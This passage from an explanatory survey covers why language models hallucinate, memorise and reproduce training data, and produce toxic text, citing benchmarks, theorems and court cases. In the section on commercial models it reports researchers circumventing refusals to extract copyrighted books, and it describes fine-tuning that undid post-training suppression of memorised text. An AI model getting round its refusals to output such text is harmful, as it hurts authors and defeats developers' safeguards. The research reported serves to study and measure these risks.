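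Take birthdays, with 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 0.20. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the first correction is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.42, so the next correction is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.0146. This gives

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A well-calibrated base model would therefore state a wrong birthday at least 18 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, in this example, an efficient and perfectly calibrated algorithm exists with an error rate of at most about 20.1 percent, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. The lower bound is much weaker for small datasets. With a million examples it drops to about 0.077 − δ, and with 100,000 it is negative, so it provides no guarantee.

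The model may remember every birthday that it saw once. The formula uses those birthdays only to estimate how many others the model never saw. The rate also does not apply equally to all birthdays, since models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's, which appears in many documents.

The bound doesn't depend on predicting one token at a time, so a model that wrote whole paragraphs at once would face it too.

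Other errors occur because the model fails to capture a pattern. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" using only the words "out of". If the same sentence with "He" is equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Later models avoid this mistake because they use more of the sentence. Kalai and colleagues also attribute errors to questions that are too hard for any practical computation, such as a request to decrypt a well-encrypted message, and to questions that differ from anything in training. For example, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may answer the more familiar question about which material is heavier.

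### Innovation in place of calibration

The term δ suggests that a model could in principle avoid hallucinating if it were badly calibrated. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) examine whether giving up calibration is enough. They return to Kalai and Vempala's original setting, which has no prompts, and replace calibration with a simpler property they call innovation, the total probability that a model places on statements outside its training data.

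This setting assumes that every training statement is true, so a model can hallucinate only if it innovates by producing statements that are not in its training data. Innovation leads to hallucination with high probability if true statements are rare among all possible statements and the training data gives no hint as to which unseen statements are true. For example, if at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, a model that places 10 percent of its probability on unseen statements will, on average, place at least 9.99 percent of its total probability on false ones. Poor calibration helps avoid hallucination only if it makes the model keep to statements in its training data, as Rote Memorizer does.

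The result also settles a question about large datasets. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala had shown that, with probability at least 1 − η,

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − K(n + 1)/(η|U|)

where K is the maximum number of true statements, n is the size of the corpus and |U| is the number of unseen statements. The last term grows with n, so for a very large corpus the bound becomes useless, and a developer might hope that enough data would cure hallucination. Kalai and Vempala could remove n only by adding another assumption. Das and Srivastava do without it. Their bounds depend on the rate of innovation, and they conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination while a model continues to innovate.

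This need not conflict with Suzuki and colleagues, whose algorithm succeeds by memorising rather than innovating. But the setting defines truth oddly. If the corpus comes from Wikipedia, every statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The setting also leaves no room for inference, because it assumes that training data give no hint about unseen statements. The link between innovation and hallucination is therefore convincing for birthdays, but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training data.

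### What abstention costs

The main objection to inevitability is that a model can output "I don't know", which is common in training data, without producing anything new. Kalai and colleagues, who derived the bound for base models, write in their summary for general readers that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". They add that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

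The calculator-and-database program avoids every falsehood by abstaining. In the birthday example, a model that never stated a wrong date would need a δ of at least 0.18, which means departing far from the training distribution. Post-training allows this.

To abstain at the right moments, a model must be able to detect that it lacks an answer. Some evidence suggests that models can. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kadavath and others, which found signals inside a model that help predict whether its answers are correct. Inconsistent answers are another clue, and software can look for them by asking the same question several times. But these signals are imperfect, so a developer who wants fewer false answers has to give up some true ones.

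An imaginary model is asked 1,000 questions. It is 95 percent confident in its answers to 600 of them, 70 percent confident in 200 and 20 percent confident in the other 200, and these confidence levels are accurate.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Answer if more than 50 percent confident | 710 | 90 | 200 |
| Answer if more than 90 percent confident | 570 | 30 | 400 |
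| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Declining the 200 least certain questions prevents 160 falsehoods and loses 40 correct answers, which many users would consider worthwhile. Raising the threshold to 90 percent prevents 60 more falsehoods but loses 140 correct answers. To avoid the last 30 errors, the model would have to decline every question. Abstention therefore loses few correct answers when the model's confidence is either very high or very low on nearly all questions, but it loses more when confidence often falls in between.

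Theorists have found a similar loss of variety. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm that sees only valid examples of an unknown language can learn to generate new ones, as Das and Srivastava recount. Eventually, all of its new strings belong to the language, but they may be only a narrow selection of the valid ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis and others show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the valid range.

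A partial answer can reduce the loss. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and mildly useful reply to the question about Kalai's birthday. A model can also leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. How readers respond to such signals is a separate interface design problem.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination to right-or-wrong grading, which gives no credit for "I don't know." Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. Model A replies "I don't know" to the other 30, while Model B guesses and gets 6 of them right. B scores 76 and A scores 70, even though B gave 24 false answers and A gave none. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, abstaining is never its best choice on such a test.

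Most of the influential tests give no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and found that nine gave none. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. Even under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

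Researchers have already built many special tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think that another one would change little while the main leaderboards still reward bluffing, so they want to change the scoring of the main tests. Each question would state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

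p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67 percent confidence.) With the 3-point penalty, Model A still scores 70, while Model B drops to 4.

Examiners have long used penalties of this kind for people, including in India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Unlike most earlier work on language models, the proposal by Kalai and colleagues states the threshold in the instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do best under a severe penalty and a less cautious one under a mild penalty, so developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. If the threshold is explicit, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering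 only when its confidence exceeds the stated number. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing error rates at several thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

The argument is sound as a description of incentives, but nobody has yet shown how much of the hallucination in real assistants it explains. Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in a talk, called it "entirely theoretical", and their paper reports no experiment in which changing the grading reduced hallucination. Developers also train on their own rewards, which may differ from public benchmarks, and the people who rate replies may prefer confident ones. If so, new scoring rules on the leaderboards would remove only part of the incentive.

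### Current rates

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a prominent benchmark, already penalises wrong answers. It contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The main score runs from −100 to 100. It rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones, so the penalty for an error corresponds to t = 0.5.

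A model that declined every question would also score 0. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly higher, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. The comparison probably understates the progress, because the new version omits questions that had become too easy.

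The leaderboard's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model states a falsehood when it fails to give the right answer, not how often its answers are false. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4 percent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, at 8 percent. On an earlier version of the leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first with 1 percent. A low rate may reflect good judgment about when to answer or just a habit of refusing, and only the accuracy score can show which.

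The figures for Fable 5.2 illustrate the difference. The model answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and has a main score of 67. If that score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or none to the other 9 percent. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly (12 out of 21). So even the model with the best overall score gives a wrong answer more often than a partial answer or none when it doesn't have the right one. This is compatible with the scoring, since answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

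*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model can support its claims. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then searches the web for evidence and reads the sources, in full where possible. A claim without support counts as a hallucination. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, which makes the task harder because an early mistake can lead to later ones.

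The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on this test from about 60 percent to about 30 percent, the best result of any configuration in the original study. GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 38.2 percent with search. Newer models have replaced both, so these numbers better indicate the value of search than the error rates of today's assistants. They are also not comparable with the 4 percent for Gemini 4, which is based on different questions, a different definition and a different denominator.

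Search helps by supplying facts that the model never learned, which is the gap that the missing mass measures. Kalai and colleagues point out that it helps less with calculation errors. When a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favors guessing over not answering.

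## Why models reproduce their training data

Language models invent facts about subjects their training data barely covered, and they also repeat some of that data word for word. This can show users copyrighted lyrics or a private telephone number. Researchers disagree about whether a model must store particular examples to be accurate, or whether developers could train equally good models that store far less.

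### Memorisation, extraction and infringement

A model has memorised a specific piece of training data when its weights encode that piece in some form. Extraction occurs when the model reproduces the data in its output, word for word or nearly so. A model may memorise passages that nobody ever manages to extract. Infringement is a legal conclusion about a copy. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, also distinguishes market substitution, which depends on whether a copy is close and complete enough for someone to use it instead of buying the original.

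Memorising a book, infringing its copyright and replacing it for readers don't always happen together. A chatbot that recites all of *Frankenstein* has memorised the novel, but it infringes nobody's copyright because the book is in the public domain. It may infringe copyright if it writes a new story with a living novelist's characters and plot, even without repeating any of the novelist's sentences. Reproducing a few dozen scattered passages from a thriller is extraction and possibly infringement, but hardly anyone would read them instead of the book.

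### How long a match has to be

A match of a few words is little evidence of memorization, since anyone writing in English might produce "two cups on the table". Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In the standard test, they give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly.

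A model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage exactly unless it gives every correct token a high probability. If that probability is 0.9 for each token, the model will produce 50 in a row only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts a passage as extracted if the model would produce the 50 tokens with a probability of at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. To check this threshold, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran the test on novels that came out after Meta had finished training its Llama 3.1 models. In one of these novels, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of about 62,000 passages reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

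Even a long match with the training data doesn't show that a model memorized the text if the prompt contains it. A chatbot told to repeat the first line of a Harry Potter book, with the line included in the prompt, has only copied the prompt. A model can also produce a long correct string by working it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number that a model could calculate without having stored it, if it has learned arithmetic.

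Exact matching can also miss passages that a model has memorised with small changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* on an early Llama model. The model had a 14 percent probability of producing the exact continuation, and a 36 percent probability of producing either that or one of two nearly identical versions. In another model, allowing small differences raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

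### Why personal data leaks in the same way

Storing a text lowers the training loss in the same way whatever the text is about, whether it is a verse of a song or a line from a web page with someone's address. The same process therefore produces both copied works and leaked personal data. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments by Carlini and others in which models trained to predict the next word had memorised telephone numbers and addresses along with long stretches of ordinary text.

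A telephone number is much shorter than 37 words, so the standard test for books would miss it. But digits are harder to predict than prose, and the chance of guessing ten random digits is one in ten billion. A short match can therefore be good evidence of memorisation if the text is unpredictable and the prompt did not contain it. It can also do more harm than a long one, because a stalker who sees a telephone number once can keep using it.

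### The argument that accuracy requires memorisation

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model has to memorise some examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. His argument concerns classification, such as naming the bird in a photograph. A few kinds of photograph are very common, such as a robin on a lawn, but there is a long tail of rare ones, such as a kingfisher half hidden by leaves at dusk. Many of the rare kinds appear exactly once in the training data, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues used to estimate how many facts a model has never seen.

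Feldman defines how far a learning algorithm has memorised the label of an example as

P(correct on the example | it was in the training data) − P(correct on the example | it was not)

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a kingfisher correctly 95 percent of the time if the photograph was in its training data and 15 percent of the time otherwise. The difference is 0.80, and Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when this difference exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5.

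Some of the examples that appear only once in the training data are of uncommon kinds that will turn up again when people use the model, so memorising them improves accuracy. Others are outliers that will probably never recur, and memorising them is useless. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two from a single example, and ignoring them all would lose the useful ones. The best strategy is therefore to memorise them all, including the outliers and even some mislabelled examples.

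Failing to memorise rare examples can make a model substantially less accurate. Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of example whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17 percent will be the only one of their kind. An algorithm that fails to fit these will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. With ten equally common labels, the best possible rate is about 15 percent. Memorised rare examples may also help a model to handle new combinations of features, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025).

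Feldman's result concerns only labels. A model can learn to label one odd photograph a kingfisher without storing the photograph. Brown and colleagues extended the argument to whole examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their tasks, each example is a string of bits that belongs to one of many groups. In every group some positions are fixed and the rest are random, and the model has to name the group of a new string. Imagine a group in which position 2 is always 1 and position 5 is always 0. The training data contains a single string from it:

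0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0

Nothing in the string shows that only positions 2 and 5 matter. To recognise another member, the model has to keep essentially the whole string and check whether new strings resemble it. A second training example, such as 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 1, would rule out the four positions where the two strings differ, and after several more examples the model could discard everything except the two fixed positions.

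Brown and colleagues prove that, for tasks of this kind, any algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy satisfies

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

Here X is the training data, which consists of n examples of d bits each, M is the trained model, and P is a complete description of the groups. The left side is the amount of information the model contains about the particular training examples, beyond what is true of the groups in general. Ω(nd) means that this amount is at least some fixed fraction of all the bits in the training data, however large n and d become. For a second task, a simplified version of next-word prediction, they prove that the model must contain nearly all the information in a large subset of the examples.

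An accurate model must store unique examples from small groups, which is a privacy risk because those examples are the most likely to be sensitive. The theorem establishes how much information a model must store, but it doesn't show that anyone could extract it. In experiments with artificial data, however, Brown and colleagues did reconstruct training examples from simple classifiers.

The proof assumes that the groups are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language, although they expect weaker results to hold without it. The argument depends on this assumption because it requires that the model be unable to tell useful details from useless ones. A language model trained on millions of web pages has plenty of evidence that the telephone number at the foot of an article on bird migration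 is irrelevant to migration, even if that number appears only once.

Later work has not closed this gap. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends the necessity result to other binary-data tasks where the algorithm has only one relevant example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear whether such results apply to more typical datasets.

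### Duplicates, privacy guarantees and capacity

The theorems concern examples that appear once, but models most readily recite text that appears many times. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their study had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online. A model learns little from the five-hundredth copy of a paragraph except its wording. Cooper and colleagues list removing such copies among the training choices that strongly affect memorisation. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, a paper by Lee and others that they cite, found that removing copies also improves models, so a model doesn't need to memorise repeated text to be accurate. Removing duplicate documents doesn't remove every repetition, though, since a famous speech may be quoted in thousands of otherwise different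 articles.

Differential privacy allows a more direct test of the theory. It mathematically guarantees that adding or removing any one training example barely changes the resulting model, so an algorithm with a strong guarantee cannot memorise individual labels. Feldman cites 2017 results from Papernot and others in which private training reached 98 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2 and 92.8 percent for the same models without it. This fits the theory, which also predicts that accuracy will fall most for rare groups. However, private training usually adds noise to the learning process, which can reduce accuracy on common examples too, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of memorisation. Small image classifiers are also a poor guide to language models.

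Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store. They trained small language models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As they added data, the stored information grew until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (model weight). They then trained models on ordinary text. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to store less about individual examples and to learn more general patterns.

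If a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens could store only about 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text. That part can still include whole books. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.2 million bits without any compression. It would take up less than a thousandth of one percent of the capacity of a model with 70 billion parameters.

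These calculations apply a measurement from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters to much larger ones, and the constant depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different set-up. Even at that figure, the novel would take up less than 0.005 percent of the larger model's capacity.

The theory therefore shows that some memorisation is necessary when there are many rare groups, few examples of each, and no way to tell which details matter. For language models, the evidence shows that memorisation is common but not that all of it is needed. A model has to store an obscure birthday to answer a question about it, but it can discuss the plot of a bestseller without storing the exact wording. Storing the wording does reduce the training loss, as it does for widely copied news articles, but few users need that accuracy,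 and developers can change the training data.

### Whole books in open-weight models

Until recently, most studies of extraction reported averages over random passages, which are of little use to an author who wants to know about one book. Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation book by book in 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had trained models on. They picked half at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular novels, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

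For each book, they moved a window of 100 tokens through the text, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that a model given the first half of the window would produce the second half exactly. They then calculated how much of the book lay in passages above a given probability. A probability of 50 percent means that the model would produce the exact second half about every second time.

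| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at 1 percent or more | The same book, at 50 percent or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 1 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A more typical case is *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, but on average only about 0.6 percent of passages from Books3. The average conceals how much it memorised of *1984*, so on its own it might seem to support OpenAI's description of regurgitation as a "rare bug".

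Larger models generally memorised more, and newer versions of Llama memorised more than older ones of similar size. Models of similar size from different developers also differed. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B. The DeepSeek and Qwen models may not have been trained on the whole book. But Cooper and colleagues found similar differences for *Harry Potter*, which they believe all the developers used, and they attribute those differences to training choices.

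The figures are lower bounds, because a longer prompt can reveal more. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80 percent with 800. To rule out false positives, the researchers also tested Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. In a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it completed only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible.

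The researchers had to supply half of the text as prompts in these tests, so the tests don't show that a person could obtain a book from a model. In a separate experiment, they gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and used software to search for the most probable continuation, one stretch at a time. The model generated the rest of the text except for the chapter headings, which the researchers inserted. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

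### Four commercial models

Commercial chatbots have post-training and filters that the open models in that study lacked. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these safeguards prevent extraction. In August and September 2025, the researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised most of the 13.

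The researchers supplied a short passage from the beginning of each book, asked the model to continue it and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. The other two did so only after the researchers had circumvented their refusals. Because the outputs were long and contained small errors, the researchers counted nearly exact passages, but only those of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered the following amounts:

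| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The experiments recovered more text from this book than from any other in copyright. Most of them recovered 10 percent or less of a book, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in the training data, and all four models failed to continue it.

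The table doesn't reliably rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each one to recover as much text as possible, and they mostly report the single best run. GPT-4.1 produced 4 percent of the book, which is still about 3,200 words, and refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted from the beginning of each chapter, so its low score partly reflects refusals rather than a lack of stored text.

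The results show that a great deal of copyrighted text remained in the weights despite post-training and filters. They are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would receive a long copied passage, and newer models have since replaced all four.

### A disputed figure

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported much broader extraction in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books. The models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, even when the further training had used only novels by a different author, Haruki Murakami.

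That percentage depends on the counting method. The researchers had each model write 100 versions of every passage, then compared each version with the entire book. They marked every run of at least five matching words, after removing any runs of five that also appeared in the summary. A word in the book counted as covered if it fell in a match from any version.

Cooper argued in September 2026 that this procedure is invalid, mainly because five words are far fewer than 37 and the large number of attempts makes chance matches more likely. A book with 300 passages would yield 30,000 outputs, together about 100 times as long as the book. If one of them contained "two cups on the table" and the book used the phrase six times, all six occurrences would count as memorised.

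Cooper's other main objection is that the summaries can leak the text. Suppose a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and their decision to go down to the marsh. A model may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book contains the same sentence, all eight words count as memorised, even though the model could have assembled them from the summary. Removing runs of five identical words doesn't prevent this. Cooper wanted the researchers to repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would show how much coverage arises without memorisation.

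Cooper also argues that the outputs could not replace the books. By a conservative estimate, the experiments on GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, and they produced scattered fragments that only someone with the original could put in order. But Cooper accepts the long matches as extraction. The longest match in a single output was about 460 words, which neither chance nor a summary could plausibly explain.

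Cooper is not a neutral referee, having co-written both of the book studies above, which use competing measures. Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. What seems to be a revised version of their paper doesn't mention the criticism, but it includes data that bear on it:

- **Length of matches.** In the tests on authors other than Murakami, average coverage was 48.5 percent. Of the covered words, 76.6 percent were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6 percent in matches of 50 or more, which is roughly 3 percent of an average book.
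- **Chance matches.** When the researchers compared a book with outputs that a model had written for an unrelated book, coverage was still 11.1 percent on average. This control could not detect leakage, because the summaries described the other book.
- **Leakage.** The similarity between a summary and its passage had almost no correlation with the longest match that the models produced. But Cooper's objection concerns the short matches, which this test did not examine.

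The revised version still lacks the control with newly published books, so Cooper is still right that the headline figure does not measure how much of a book a model has memorised. The long matches are better evidence of memorisation. With GPT-4o, matches of at least 50 words covered 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44 percent of *The Hunger Games*, so the model had evidently stored large parts of some books, though not of most.

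Liu and colleagues also compared stages of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model reached 92 percent coverage, with matches of up to 2,680 words. Post-training reduced coverage to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and further training on Murakami's novels raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. These percentages use the disputed measure, but such a large recovery suggests that post-training had mostly hidden the text rather than removed it.

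### Whether a model contains copies

If a model has memorised a book, a court may have to decide whether the model itself is a copy, even if it never outputs a sentence of the book. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London disagreed on this question. The German society that manages music rights brought the Munich case, *GEMA v OpenAI*. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both extracted text and the memorised text inside a model can be infringing copies. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

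The London case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court found no copyright infringement because the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained" (quoted in Liu et al.).

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they applied different national laws to different kinds of model, and the London decision depended on a finding about what Stable Diffusion stores. Liu and colleagues think the High Court might have found infringement if the evidence had shown copies in the weights. The studies of books suggest that whether a model contains a copy can vary from one book to another, even within the same model, since Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* in a sense in which it doesn't contain *Sandman Slim*.

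Whether a model contains copies of its training data also affects which country's law applies. Liu and colleagues explain that a British court cannot hear a claim about copying that took place only abroad, so a developer may prefer to train its models in a country with permissive laws. But if the finished model contains copies, distributing it in Britain could infringe British copyright wherever it was trained.

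In the United States, the courts in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta* held in 2025 that training on books can be fair use. Both noted that the authors had not shown that the models could output substantial copies of their work. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised much of a book might count as a derivative work, although fair use might protect that too. If it didn't, damages could reach $150,000 per book, and a court could order the model destroyed. But their results also make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because a model may have memorised one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

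Responsibility for an infringing output may depend on how hard it was to obtain. Cooper and colleagues consider the case against a developer stronger when a simple prompt produces a copied passage than when someone has to run thousands of prompts to get one. A filter that blocks long matches could therefore reduce a developer's liability for outputs. But the filter would not change the weights, so under the Munich ruling the model itself could still be an infringing copy.

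## Why models produce toxic output

Models can learn to write abuse from their training text, much as they learn to recite *Harry Potter*. But a model can also assemble a new insult from ordinary words, so removing duplicates and blocking copied passages does little to prevent toxic output. The argument that this failure is intrinsic starts from the training text, which contains toxic passages. A model that fits the text well can produce more of the same. Post-training makes such output less likely but doesn't remove the ability. No fixed rule can catch what remains, because the same words may be abuse in one setting and part of a history lesson in another.

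### Toxic text in the training data

In a sample of 3 million web pages, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found toxic content in 4.1 percent of the material from Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered archive of the web. More than half of that content was sexual. The toxic share was still 2.11 percent in C4 and 3.9 percent in FineWeb, two collections drawn from the same archive, although their makers had filtered out pages with hateful or sexual keywords.

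Keyword lists miss abuse that uses no offensive words. Automated classifiers also make mistakes, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) cites evidence that they overestimate the toxicity of sentences like "I'm a gay man" and of text in African American English. Filtering training data with such a classifier could remove much of what Black authors have written, and the model might then work less well for Black users.

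Filtering can also reduce a model's abilities. In a 2023 study by Longpre and others, models trained on filtered text were worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. Developers can instead rewrite harmful passages or add context to them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that this greatly reduces the harmful content in a collection. Developers can therefore control how much toxic text a model is trained on, but they would need a perfect classifier to remove all of it.

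### An early test of base models

Gehman and colleagues tested five models released between 2018 and 2020, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every first half, up to 20 tokens long. Perspective API, a widely used classifier, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic.

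In 25 continuations per opening, GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87 percent of the toxic openings and 50 percent of the non-toxic ones. The second figure shows that toxic output doesn't require a hostile user, but the risk per continuation may be far lower than 50 percent. If every non-toxic opening carried the same risk and the continuations were independent, a rate of 2.7 percent per continuation would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.50).

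All five were base models, with no post-training to make them decline or answer politely, so these scores do not describe current assistants. The openings included far more toxic sentences than ordinary web text does. Perspective also counts comments that are merely rude or unreasonable as toxic, and it agreed with the researchers' judgments on only 80 percent of a sample of GPT-2's output.

Training could already reduce toxic output substantially in 2020. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, the share of harmless openings that drew at least one toxic continuation fell from 48 to 23 percent. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced it only to 43 percent. Still, 327 openings drew a highly toxic continuation from every model they tested, including the modified ones.

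The results for CTRL-WIKI in RealToxicityPrompts don't show whether training only on clean text would reduce toxic output. Given harmless openings, CTRL-WIKI produced toxic text almost as often as the other models (44 percent). RealToxicityPrompts describes it as trained only on Wikipedia, but it was the general model CTRL with a label that asked for text in the style of Wikipedia.

### Toxic data that made a model easier to control

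In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether developers should remove toxic text from training data at all. They suspected that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity would disturb those concepts too. More examples might give the model a more distinct representation of toxicity, which would be easier to suppress.

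The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. Each version was trained on the same clean text from C4, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25 percent, and trained every version twice with different random starting points. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text more accurately in the version with 25 percent 4chan than in the one with none, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

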